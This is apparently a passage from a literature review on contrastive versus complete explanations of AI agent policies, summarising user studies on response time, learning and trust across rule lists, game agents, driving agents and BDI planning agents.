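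### Replication

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the maze experiment as of December 2026. Lage's *Curriculum vitae* lists a version of the paper in preparation for a 2022 conference on user interfaces, but that version does not seem to have appeared. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compares full and contrastive answers with human participants, but its agents are hand-written programs that reason from explicit beliefs and goals, so it cannot confirm or overturn a result about decision trees for whole policies.

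A useful replication would use more than two policies per condition, alternate the order of the blocks and report the average times in seconds. It would also need roughly 100 participants, twice as many as the original had, to give a paired test an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.28, which is about the size seen with two small trees.

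## How explanation length and named concepts affect response time

A contrastive tree may have fewer leaves than a complete one, and some of its leaves rely on a rule defined elsewhere. Both differences could affect how long people take to use it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of similar differences in lists of rules. An extra line added about one second to response time, while an extra concept that the reader had to work out added about six seconds.

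Lage and Doshi-Velez worked on both this research and the later maze experiment. This research extended *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The first author of that paper is Menaka Narayanan, who is a different person from Sanjana Narayanan of the maze experiment.

### Recipes and medicines for aliens

Participants read rules that the researchers had written by hand but presented as the work of a machine learning system that had studied aliens. The rules gave an alien's food preferences in three experiments and its medical treatment in the other three. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from what they already knew about food or medicine, and each question was about a different alien. A dictionary on the screen listed what belonged to each category (bagels, rice and pasta are grains, for example).

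Each line of a rule list pairs a condition, such as "rainy and grumpy", with an output, such as "dairy or vegetables". Participants used the lists for three tasks. In the prediction task, which the paper calls simulation, they recommended something that would satisfy the alien. In the verification task, they checked a recommendation already on the screen. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change its satisfaction with the recommendation.

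Lage and colleagues varied the lists in three ways, each in one recipe experiment and one medicine experiment.

| What varied | Levels | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output | 18 |
| Cognitive chunks | 1, 3 or 5 chunks, named or unnamed | 18 |
| Repeated terms | Each input condition appears 2, 3, 4 or 5 times | 12 |

A cognitive chunk is a newly defined concept that the reader must work out to use the explanation. In an example of a named chunk from the 2018 paper, one line defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and later rules use the word "windy". The unnamed version has no such definition, and its rules use the full phrase instead of "windy".

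The researchers recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk for each experiment, 900 in all. They kept only those who got all three practice questions right on the first or second try, then removed six more who spent over five minutes on a question. This left 367 people, or 41% of the recruits, with 52 to 70 in each experiment. As in the maze experiment, the results come from people who could already do the task reasonably well.

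### The cost in seconds

Lage and colleagues analysed response times for correct answers only, subtracting each person's average time from their individual times. They then fitted a linear regression to estimate how many seconds each change adds when the other factors stay the same.

| Change to the rule list | Recipes | Medicines | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s | In one domain |
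| One more term in each output | +1.6 s | +2.4 s | In one domain |
| One more chunk | +5.9 s | +6.0 s | In both |
| Leaving the chunks unnamed | −7.9 s | −13.0 s | In both |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s | In neither |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added 8 or 9 seconds to response time, and going from one chunk to five added about 24. The paper uses the strict Bonferroni correction across all the tests in its six experiments. Its tables list 66 tests, so the significance threshold is about 0.0008.

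In the paper's text, the significant effects of lines and output terms are in the recipe domain, but in its tables, the significant p-values are for medicines. The same reversal occurs elsewhere in the results, so the two labels are probably swapped in either the text or the tables. This matters little here, because the estimates for the two domains are similar and every effect in the table has the same direction in both.

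The times added by lines and chunks are not quite comparable, because participants needed every chunk to reach the answer but could skim an extra line and move on if it didn't apply. Part of the gap between one second per line and six per chunk may therefore arise because skimming is faster than working something out. This would fit the experiment by Piltaver and colleagues, in which the depth of the correct leaf affected answer times more than the number of leaves did.

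People answered each question 8 to 13 seconds faster when the chunks had no names, although the researchers had expected named chunks to save time by breaking a long condition into smaller pieces. The lists had three chunks on average, so the difference is roughly 3 or 4 seconds per chunk. Lage and colleagues suggest that a named chunk may take longer because the reader has to use two lines, one that defines the concept and one that uses it. Names may also have made the lists harder to scan. The experiments did not test either explanation.

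Difficulty ratings mostly followed response time. People rated lists as harder when they had more lines, longer outputs or more chunks, and these effects were significant after correction in both domains. The preference for unnamed chunks was significant in only one domain, and the effect of repetition was not significant in either. However, the ratings may not be an independent check. The researchers note that people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish faster, so they may have preferred whatever they could finish quickly.

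None of the changes to the lists had a reliable effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first, as in the maze experiment, so any difficulty probably led to slower responses rather than more errors. In pilot studies, accuracy fell considerably when the researchers set a time limit or asked people to answer quickly.

The task affected response time about as much as the explanation did. People answered prediction questions, the kind used in the maze experiment, fastest. Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer than prediction, and counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer. More complex lists generally slowed people down in all three tasks, which makes it more likely that the findings apply beyond a single kind of question.

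### "Same as Alice" as a named concept

In a contrastive tree, "same as Alice" is similar to "windy" in a rule list, since both stand for a rule defined elsewhere. Replacing "windy" with its definition turns the named list into the unnamed one, just as replacing "same as Alice" with her rule turns the contrastive tree into a complete one. If the comparison holds, a contrastive tree may save lines but add a more demanding kind of work for the reader. This is an inference, since nobody has tested the two side by side.

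The figures from the alien experiments allow a rough estimate of how tree size and an extra chunk would affect response time in the maze. In the maze condition where only the contrastive tree was small, it had about five fewer leaves than the complete tree, which would save about 5 seconds per question at one second per line. One extra chunk would add about 6 seconds, but only on the half of the questions that ended at "same as Alice", so it would add an average of 3 seconds per question. The contrastive tree would then be about 2 seconds faster, a difference the maze experiment could easily have missed. The real saving is probably smaller, because a reader can follow one branch of a tree but has to search a rule list. With trees of equal size, the extra chunk would still add time and there would be no saving from fewer leaves, which fits the contrastive tree's slower times in the maze.

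The analogy between Alice's rule and the alien chunks has weaknesses. Participants in the maze experiment had memorised Alice's rule, whereas the definitions of the chunks were on the screen. Remembering a rule saves looking it up, but keeping it in mind may slow everything else, so it's hard to say which takes longer overall. Alice's rule also stayed the same for the whole block, while each alien came with new concepts to work out. A reader needs to know whether "windy" is true before choosing a rule, but needs Alice's move only after reaching a leaf. Participants were also not clearly slower on maze questions that ended at "same as Alice" than on the others, which counts against the analogy.

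How much a named concept slows people down may depend on how familiar it is. "Windy" is an arbitrary label for "checking the news or coughing", so people can't infer the meaning from the name. Lage and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment by Schmid and others in which concepts that people could recognise sometimes made prediction faster. A familiar contrast policy may have the same effect.

### Policies trained to have short explanations

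Some researchers have built methods on the assumption that a short list of differences is easy to understand. In *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, Yao, Parbhoo, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2022) train a policy to improve on one the user already knows while limiting the differences between the two. One of their examples is a fitness app that recommends weightlifting instead of stretching after cardio and predicts that this will improve fat loss.

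The software first finds states where the two policies usually take different actions and usually lead to different next states, then groups them into regions that can be described by simple rules. It estimates how the new policy would change the outcomes the user cares about, and reports the difference as unknown if the data are inconclusive. The explanation describes what the agent will do in each region instead of its old action, and whether the results will be better or worse.

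Unlike the contrastive trees in the maze, this explanation names both the old action and the new one, so a reader doesn't have to recall the old policy to understand a change. It also leaves out states where the policies act differently but reach the same next state, so someone using it to predict actions could get them wrong in those states.

To keep the explanation short, the training method adds a budget κ to the usual goal of maximising reward:

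$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} R(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \kappa$$

Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s. C is 1 if the action differs from the old policy's most likely action, and 0 otherwise. The agent can therefore depart from the old policy an average of at most κ times per run. A smaller κ keeps the new policy closer to the old one but may reduce its reward.

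The budget controls the length of the explanation only indirectly, because it counts departures during a run, while the explanation lists regions. If the agent changes its action in one state that it passes through ten times, the change uses ten units of the budget but takes one line to explain. Ten changes in states the agent rarely visits could use less than one unit but take ten lines to explain.

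Yao and colleagues tried the method on an 11-state example and a two-dimensional navigation task. In the navigation task, the best policy without a budget needed an explanation with three changes. With κ set to 2, the agent collected less reward but spent more time in the area the user preferred. No people took part, so the results show that the method can find policies close to the old one, but not that users understand them better. The alien experiments give the premise some support, since fewer lines saved time, but they don't show that a short list of differences is easier to use than a complete description.

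### Tests since 2025

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the length of an explanation of a learned policy and timed people using it. Researchers often use length as a substitute for such a test. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) cut one tree for landing a simulated spacecraft from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. They measure interpretability by the number of leaves, but acknowledge that a larger tree with clear attributes might be more readable and call for user studies. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) also uses length as one measure of quality. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, contrastive answers were expected to impose a lower cognitive load because they were shorter.

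Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, estimate the effort of predicting one move from the time a computer takes to work out an action, and the effort of reading the whole policy from the program's size in bytes. A large tree can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because each prediction uses only one path. This distinction helps to explain why halving the number of leaves made so little difference in the maze.

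Two recent experiments address this question only indirectly. Qian and colleagues recorded how long 50 people took to predict four actions, but everyone used the same tree, so the times cannot be used to compare explanation lengths. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants who received explanations took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario, compared with 3.68 for those who did not, but the difference was not significant. Extra reading may not slow people down much when the task already takes several minutes, although times varied so widely that the experiment could have missed a modest slowdown.

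The best recent evidence on length comes from a study of rules for classifying vehicles, which are not learned policies. In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026), 186 people played soldiers at a checkpoint and decided whether approaching vehicles were hostile. Each person had three minutes to learn one of three aids: a short decision tree with four leaves, a full tree with eight, or a risk table. All three aids gave the same answer as each other for every vehicle, so both trees are complete explanations in the sense used here. The short tree sometimes gave an answer after one or two questions, while the full tree always required three.

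| | Short tree | Full tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trials needed to learn the aid (minimum 40) | 47.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median total time spent viewing feedback | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Average error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Average score on a surprise memory test | 98.0% | 91.0% | 82.3% |

Keller and colleagues call all the effects large in their abstract, but those they report for learning and errors range from small to medium-large. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of fewer leaves from that of fewer questions, and it didn't measure answer time. Still, a shorter rule was easier to learn and remember. This may be more relevant to Alice's policy than to Bob's tree, since participants had to memorise only Alice's policy. The finding suggests that a contrastive explanation will work better when the contrast policy is short.

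### What people lose when an explanation leaves things out

How quickly people answer a single question measures only part of their understanding. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied what people learned about a music recommender from explanations that varied in soundness (how truthfully they describe the system) and completeness (how much of the system they describe). Completeness here is broader than in "complete explanation", which covers only the agent's action in each state.

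The 17 participants listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had picked each one. The researchers scored each participant's understanding of how the system worked (their mental model) by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the most sound and most complete explanations, and most of the group with medium soundness and completeness scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium group to do best, because the fullest explanations might overwhelm people.

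Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People with highly complete explanations named on average 5.5 features that the recommender used, against 4.3 for the others, and made fewer false claims about features (4.6 against 6.3). Those with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst mental models. Each group had only four or five people, so this evidence is suggestive at best, and the researchers describe the study as qualitative.

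In a more recent study, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants similarly gave higher ratings to explanations that included how agents' tasks depended on one another than to a simpler baseline that left this out. The two versions differed in content as well as complexity, so the result does not mean that people prefer longer explanations in general.

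Readers of a contrastive explanation have to supply what it leaves out from their knowledge of the old policy. They may remember that policy imperfectly, or believe they know it when they don't. They would then fill in "same as contrast" with the wrong action, and nothing in the explanation would correct them. The maze experiment largely avoided this problem by training participants and checking their memory.

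## Contrasts between single actions and their consequences

Someone who asks why an agent did one thing instead of another has already chosen the alternative for comparison (the foil), and the answer needs to cover only one decision or a short stretch of behaviour. In three experiments, people learned more when they were given such local contrasts, alone or with other material, than when they were given less. However, none of the experiments gave a comparison group a complete explanation or reported how long people took to answer, so they provide only indirect evidence for choosing between complete and contrastive explanations.

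### From a "why not" question to a foil policy

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) describe how an agent could answer a question about its behaviour by comparing the consequences of its own policy with those of the user's alternative. In their example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to a goal at the top right. Every step carries a small penalty, and a forest square carries a larger one. Stepping into a trap or next to a monster ends the run with a large penalty. A user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

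The first step is to turn this question into a policy. The agent has learned a value Q_t(s, a) for every state and action, which is the total reward it expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The method adds a second set of values, Q_I, which raises only the actions the user asked about:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The foil policy then chooses actions from Q_f the same way the agent chooses them from Q_t. Suppose the learned values on the agent's current square are 8 for "up" and 5 for "right", so the agent goes up. To make the foil policy go right, Q_I must add more than 3 to the value of "right". If it adds 3.5, "right" is worth 8.5 and the foil policy chooses it.

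The software learns Q_I by simulating the user's route and giving a bonus for each action on it. The bonus shrinks with the distance d from the square where the question arose, according to the weight

$$w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

where σ sets how far the user's wishes reach. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, which would cut a bonus of 3.5 to about 1.3. If "up" still led "right" by 3 there, the foil policy would go up again. By a distance of 3σ the weight is about 0.0001, and the foil policy is practically the learned one.

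The rest of the bonus depends on the difference between the immediate rewards of the user's action and the learned action. The printed formula subtracts the learned action's reward from the reward of the user's action, so the bonus is negative whenever the user's action earns less. The bonus needs to be positive in that case, so the formula probably has the two rewards in the wrong order.

This foil follows the user's suggestion for a few steps and then returns to the agent's own policy, unlike Alice's fixed rule in the maze. It may depart from the suggestion early if another action is expected to bring more reward. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the simulation shows how the agent would behave if someone steered it toward the suggestion. But the user may have had a different continuation in mind, and the answer would then describe the consequences of a plan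 the user never proposed.

### Keeping only the differences

The second step is to simulate both policies from the current state. For a chosen number of steps, the software uses a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, to predict the most likely result of each action. It then translates the two runs into terms such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest", because raw coordinates and rewards would mean little to most people.

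The last step compares the two lists of consequences. In a simplified, invented case, the learned policy L and the foil policy F lead to these situations:

$$L = \{\text{wall}, \text{forest}, \text{goal}\} \qquad F = \{\text{wall}, \text{trap nearby}, \text{monster}\}$$

| Content of the answer | Set | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the learned policy leads to | L | wall, forest, goal |
| Only what is unique to the learned policy | L \ F | forest, goal |
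| What is unique to either policy | L △ F | forest, goal, trap nearby, monster |

The contrastive answer normally uses the second row. It omits the wall, which the agent would meet on either route, and states that the agent will pass through the forest and reach the goal. This answer is never longer than the full list in the first row. But it also omits the monster on the suggested route, which is why the agent takes the other one. A user would learn that the suggested route doesn't reach the goal, but not what goes wrong on it.

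The third row, which van der Waa and colleagues offer as a more extensive alternative, includes the monster. In this example it is longer than the full list of the learned policy's consequences, because a foil that goes badly wrong shares few consequences with the learned policy.

Even the full list covers only one run from one starting state, so it is not a complete explanation of the policy. Someone who read it might not be able to predict the agent's move from another square.

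### A survey of preferences

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people example explanations for the grid. Some covered only the next action and others the whole policy. Some contrasted the action or policy with the second-best one, using the second row of the table above, while others listed all the consequences. Participants saw the explanations in pairs, chose the one that better helped them understand the agent, and reported which properties had guided their choices.

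People said they preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers caution that explanations of a single action may have seemed trivial because the grid was so simple that the best next move was usually obvious.

The survey's materials allowed a comparison between contrastive explanations and full lists, but the paper gives no separate result for it. Participants' preference for ample information might favour the full lists, or it might equally reflect their preference for explanations of strategy, since even a contrastive account of a whole route can contain more than a full account of one step. The survey also measured only preference, so it can't show which explanations people read faster or understood better. Participants had asked no question of their own, so the foil was the agent's second choice rather than something they had expected.

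### Causal answers about a StarCraft II agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested whether answers to "why" and "why not" questions help people predict what an agent will do. The agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. The researchers drew a graph by hand showing which variables influence which others under each action. The software learned the strength of those influences while the agent trained.

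To explain an action, the software follows the graph from the action to the reward. The paper calls this whole chain a complete explanation of the action. Lipton and Miller use "complete" in a similar sense, but the chain covers a single decision, not the policy. Because a long chain could overwhelm people, the answers given to participants included only the action's immediate effect and the final goal.

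For a "why not" question, the software builds one shortened chain for the action the agent took and another for the action the user asked about. It then keeps the agent's goal and the parts where the chains differ. In the paper's example, the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, but the calculation for barracks assumes three. The answer is that building a depot is more desirable because it provides more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

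This answer contains almost nothing about barracks. It mentions neither the one depot nor the three, and it would answer "why did you build a supply depot?" nearly as well. The contrast determines what the software selects, but a reader might not recognise the result as a comparison.

The experiment had 120 participants in four groups of 30. After learning to recognise the agent's actions, they watched five clips of about 15 seconds. The groups with explanations could ask as often as they liked why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. They saw the answer as a sentence with the relevant part of the graph. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction none.

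| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal answers | 10.90 |
| Causal answers with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Statements about one relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Game clips only | 8.53 |

People given the standard causal answers did significantly better than those given only clips (p = 0.006) and those given statements about a relevant variable (p = 0.034). The paper's text swaps these two p-values, but its table pairs the lower one with the larger difference. The gap of about 2.4 points between the first group and the last is roughly one more correct prediction out of eight. People given the more detailed causal answers did not score significantly better than either comparison group, or significantly worse than those given the standard ones.

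The statements about a relevant variable had the form "action A is likely to increase variable P". They used one template from *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009), which proposed combining several templates until together they fully justified the agent's choice. A single template is a much weaker explanation because it names an effect of the action without linking it to the agent's goal. People in the causal groups therefore had more information.

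None of the four groups therefore received a complete explanation, and none received contrastive answers alone. People who received causal answers could ask both "why" and "why not" questions, but the paper doesn't report how often they asked each or compare predictions after each kind of answer. Participants who asked more questions did not score higher. The result is good evidence that linking actions to goals helps people make predictions, but it doesn't show how much the "why not" answers contributed, if at all.

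The prediction task was also harder than the maze task in that people had to apply what they remembered from earlier clips, whereas in the maze the tree stayed on the screen. In half of the tasks, the agent's behaviour followed a causal chain people had already seen. In the other half, they had to combine chains, and they did slightly worse. Explanations that people can use from memory may differ from those that work best when they stay in view, which is another reason not to compare these scores with the maze results.

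Participants rated the causal answers as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable statements. Although predictions were better with the causal answers, neither participants' ratings of their own understanding nor any of their ratings of trust differed significantly between the two types of explanation.

### Watching the alternative action

In the StarCraft experiment, people read about the action the agent didn't take. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) instead showed people what would have happened after such an action, using agents that drove a car on a simulated highway. At a chosen moment, the software makes the agent take its second-best action, then follow its normal policy for several more steps. A short video shows the real car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle moving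 away from it.

The paper calls these outcomes counterfactual, but only the action changes, so the explanation is contrastive.

Amitai and colleagues compared the videos with reward decomposition, which splits the agent's expected reward into its sources. They trained three agents to prioritize changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-most lane to different degrees. A bar for each source shows how much reward the agent's chosen action is expected to bring from that source. Reward decomposition gives a fairly full account of the reward expected from one decision, but it does not completely explain the policy.

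Participants saw four scenes for each agent and then judged, for every pair of rewards, which one the agent prioritized. They could go back to the explanations while answering. In the first study, each person saw only one kind of explanation, and 115 people remained after exclusions. In the second, 49 people saw all three kinds of explanation, each with a different agent.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
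|---|---|---|
| Video of both outcomes, with reward bars for both actions | 64% | 63% |
| Reward bars for the chosen action | 45% | 48% |
| Video of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Scenes with no further explanation | 31% | not tested |

*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), a short report on an earlier version of the studies, mentions that participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent between two rewards. If the later studies kept that option, guessing would give an average score of 33%. People who saw only the scenes scored no higher than that, and the video alone raised the score by 11 percentage points.

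The combination scored higher than the video and the bars in both studies (p < 0.001 for each comparison), while the video and the bars did not differ significantly. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice could have raised its scores. The first study doesn't have this problem, and its scores were almost the same.

People who saw only bars saw them for the chosen action. The combined condition added the video and also bars for the alternative, so people could see directly which reward the agent had given up and which it had gained. That contrast alone might account for much of the improvement, and a condition with both sets of bars and no video would have shown whether it does. Without that condition, the results don't establish that people need both the outcomes and the reasons.

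In the second study, the combination worked best, but 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last, and one called it too confusing. The video was ranked first by 28. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the conditions. In the first study, average satisfaction was highest among people who saw no explanation, although they had the fewest correct answers.

The choice of scenes also mattered. Amitai and colleagues picked moments where the two actions led to states of very different value to the agent. An earlier way of choosing scenes had failed because the agent returned to its path right after the forced action, so the two videos looked almost the same. When the researchers instead sampled scenes by how often the agent encountered them, the less informative scenes were of little use except to people with the combined explanation.

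A contrast therefore needs a foil whose consequences differ from those of the agent's action. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of alternative actions instead of just one. The foil policies of van der Waa and colleagues already do this, because the bonus keeps favouring the user's actions for several steps.

### Contrasts with a likely human choice

The highway videos used the agent's second-best action as the foil, whether or not viewers would have expected it. The exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues used a foil that people were likely to choose, but it concerned decision support rather than a learned policy.

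Participants recommended one of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional people. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then another five alone. Their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, measured how much they had learned.

The researchers trained a model to predict the foil, using 100 answers from 20 other people. For a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended pilates, while the model predicted that a person would choose resistance training. The contrastive explanation stated that resistance training builds muscle better, but explained why pilates is better for flexibility. The one-sided explanation, which the paper calls unilateral, covered intensity, goals and preferences but did not mention resistance training.

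| Help on the 14 middle questions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| None | 32% |

The predicted contrast had a significant (p = 0.02) but modest advantage over the one-sided explanation, with an effect size of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). The difference of eight percentage points amounts to less than half a question out of five. Participants also answered the final questions straight after the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

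The one-sided explanation is the closest to a complete one in this experiment, because it was meant to list every factor in favour of the AI's choice. But it was incomplete even for that one decision, because the researchers instructed the language model that wrote the explanations to leave out any way in which the recommended exercise might not be ideal. Its readers, unlike readers of the contrastive explanation, never learned what they would give up by choosing that exercise.

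The researchers also gave the language model different inputs for the two kinds of explanation. For the contrast, it received the factors on which each exercise was better, as calculated by a scoring model based on an expert's judgments. For the one-sided explanation, it received only the recommended exercise, the person's description and a general list of factors. People may therefore have learned more from the contrasts partly because the contrasts contained more of the expert's knowledge.

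Participants' ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly between the five conditions, so they do not support Miller's view that contrastive explanations reduce cognitive burden. The contrasts covered fewer factors than the one-sided explanations but also required people to consider a second exercise, and these two effects may have offset each other. A single question is also a fairly coarse measure of mental demand.

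Contrast also did not help people avoid following the AI's mistakes. The researchers made four of the AI's 14 recommendations wrong, and people followed the wrong ones 58% of the time with either the predicted contrast or the one-sided explanation. In those cases the foil was wrong too, so neither of the two exercises shown in the contrast was correct. When participants rejected the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to pick the foil if they had seen it, whether it was random or predicted.

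People who gave an answer first and then saw a contrast with it did not learn significantly more than people who received one-sided explanations, even though a person's own answer should be the ideal foil because nobody has to guess it. One reason may be that they saw fewer contrasts, since anyone whose answer matched the AI's received a one-sided explanation instead. They also felt less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw a contrast with their predicted answer before answering, perhaps because being corrected afterward is less pleasant. These two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

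The predicted contrast also worked better for people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs. They got 52% of the final questions right, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked how often their predicted human choice matched the scoring model's second-best exercise, the kind of foil used in the highway videos. The two matched for 63% of 1,000 fictional people. If agents and their users differ to a similar extent, more than a third of contrasts with the agent's second choice would miss what the user expected. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* warns designers against this mismatch.

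## Full and contrastive answers from planning agents, 2026

The agents in Michael Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, which appeared at a conference on autonomous agents in May 2026, follow goals and plans that a programmer wrote by hand, not learned policies. The study is relevant because Winikoff gave some people a full answer and others a contrastive answer about the same action. Participants trusted the agents more with contrastive answers, but they did not consistently prefer those answers, and their ratings of their own understanding hardly differed. Winikoff did not measure response time or ask anyone to predict an action.

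A full answer here lists the agent's reasons for a single action, so it is not a complete explanation of a policy.

### Collecting the reasons for an action

A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent keeps a record of what it believes and wants, and chooses among plans for getting what it wants. Winikoff represents these plans as a tree with a goal at the top, smaller goals below it and actions at the bottom. Some goals require the agent to carry out every branch, while for others it picks one branch whose condition holds.

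The running example comes from *Why Bad Coffee?*, an earlier paper by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues that introduced the method for full answers. An agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen's coffee is free but poor, and the machine requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann has decent coffee in her office, but it is available only when she is there. The shop sells good coffee.

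Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent fetches its own card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee. A user asks why it fetched its own card. To answer, the software collects three kinds of reasons:

- **Desires** are the goals above the action in the tree. The software leaves out any goal that only presents a choice, because "I want to get coffee" is less informative than a goal such as getting kitchen coffee.
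- **Beliefs** include the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
- **Preferences**, which the paper calls valuings, explain why the agent passed over options that were available.

This gives six factors, listed in the table below.

### Filtering the answer with a foil

Now suppose the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's. Either card would have led to coffee from the kitchen, so the reasons for choosing the kitchen don't explain the choice of card. The software finds the lowest point in the tree where the action and the foil diverge, which here is the choice of card, and drops the reasons from higher up, leaving two factors.

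| Factor in the full answer | Kind | Kept if the foil is a colleague's card | Kept if the foil is going to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wants kitchen coffee | Desire | No | Yes |
| It has its own card | Belief | Yes | Yes |
| A staff card is available | Belief | No | Yes |
| Ann is not in her office | Belief | No | Yes |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Preference | Yes | Yes |
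| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | No | Yes |

The last column is a new calculation from the published formulas. The kitchen and the shop branch apart at the top of the tree, so when the shop is the foil, the contrastive answer keeps all six factors. Two of them, Ann's absence and the agent's preference between cards, don't explain why it chose the kitchen over the shop. A contrastive answer is never longer than the full one, but it can be just as long and can still include irrelevant reasons.

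The software also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, reasoning that someone who asks about one action implies that it was the first one they didn't expect.

If the user asks only "why?", the software works out an answer for every valid foil and merges the answers. The shop is a valid foil in the coffee example, so the merged answer again has all six factors. To get a short answer, the user has to name a fairly close alternative.

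### Answer length in 1,000 random trees

To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random plan trees, each with at least 20 nodes and no more than five levels. For every action and every valid foil, he compared the number of factors in the full and contrastive answers. The median contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer had more than about ten factors, even though full answers reached about 25. Contrastive answers were also much shorter for two plan trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics program.

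This is partly because a full answer includes preconditions of earlier actions, so it tends to get longer as the agent gets further through its plan. A contrastive answer includes only the preconditions of the action in question.

The random trees probably exaggerate this difference. In a hand-written plan, earlier actions often bring about the preconditions of later ones. Walking to the shop, for example, puts the agent at the shop, so the software leaves "I was at the shop" out of the full answer. The published code for the random trees gives actions preconditions but no effects, so the full answers never get shorter this way.

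The count also treats all factors alike and does not measure the effort of reading them. Winikoff's study with people did not measure that effort either.

### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for research studies, and received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed too much, leaving 104. The reported averages imply that 34 of them saw contrastive answers and 35 saw full ones, so the other 35 saw no explanation.

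Excluding people for inconsistent trust ratings is a little risky when trust is also an outcome. If one kind of answer made people's ratings less consistent, the exclusions would have changed the groups the study compared.

Each participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Every scenario described the situation and the agent's action, and two of the three groups then read an explanation. At the end, all 104 participants saw both answers for each scenario and chose between them on a five-point scale. The factor counts below come from the published wording.

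| Scenario | Action | Factors, full and contrastive | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | 5, 1 | Contrastive |
| 2 | Robot mixes the ingredients by hand | 3, 1 | Contrastive |
| 3 | Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | 4, 1 | Full |
| 4 | Drone flies towards a charging station | 4, 1 | Full |
| 5 | Drone hands supplies to a responder | 7, 3 | No significant preference |
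| 6 | Drone flies towards the supply depot | 7, 2 | No significant preference |

In scenario 6, the lack of an overall preference hides a split, with one cluster of participants favouring each answer.

The amount of shortening does not explain these preferences. Cutting three factors to one was popular in scenario 2, while cutting four to one was unpopular in scenarios 3 and 4. No full answer had more than seven factors, so the study did not cover the long answers for which the calculated saving was greatest.

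The contrastive answers mentioned a foil only in scenarios 4 and 5. In the other four scenarios, they gave fewer reasons, and participants had no way of knowing which alternative had determined the selection. Participants could hardly have recognised these shorter answers as contrastive, so in those scenarios the study compared long answers with short ones.

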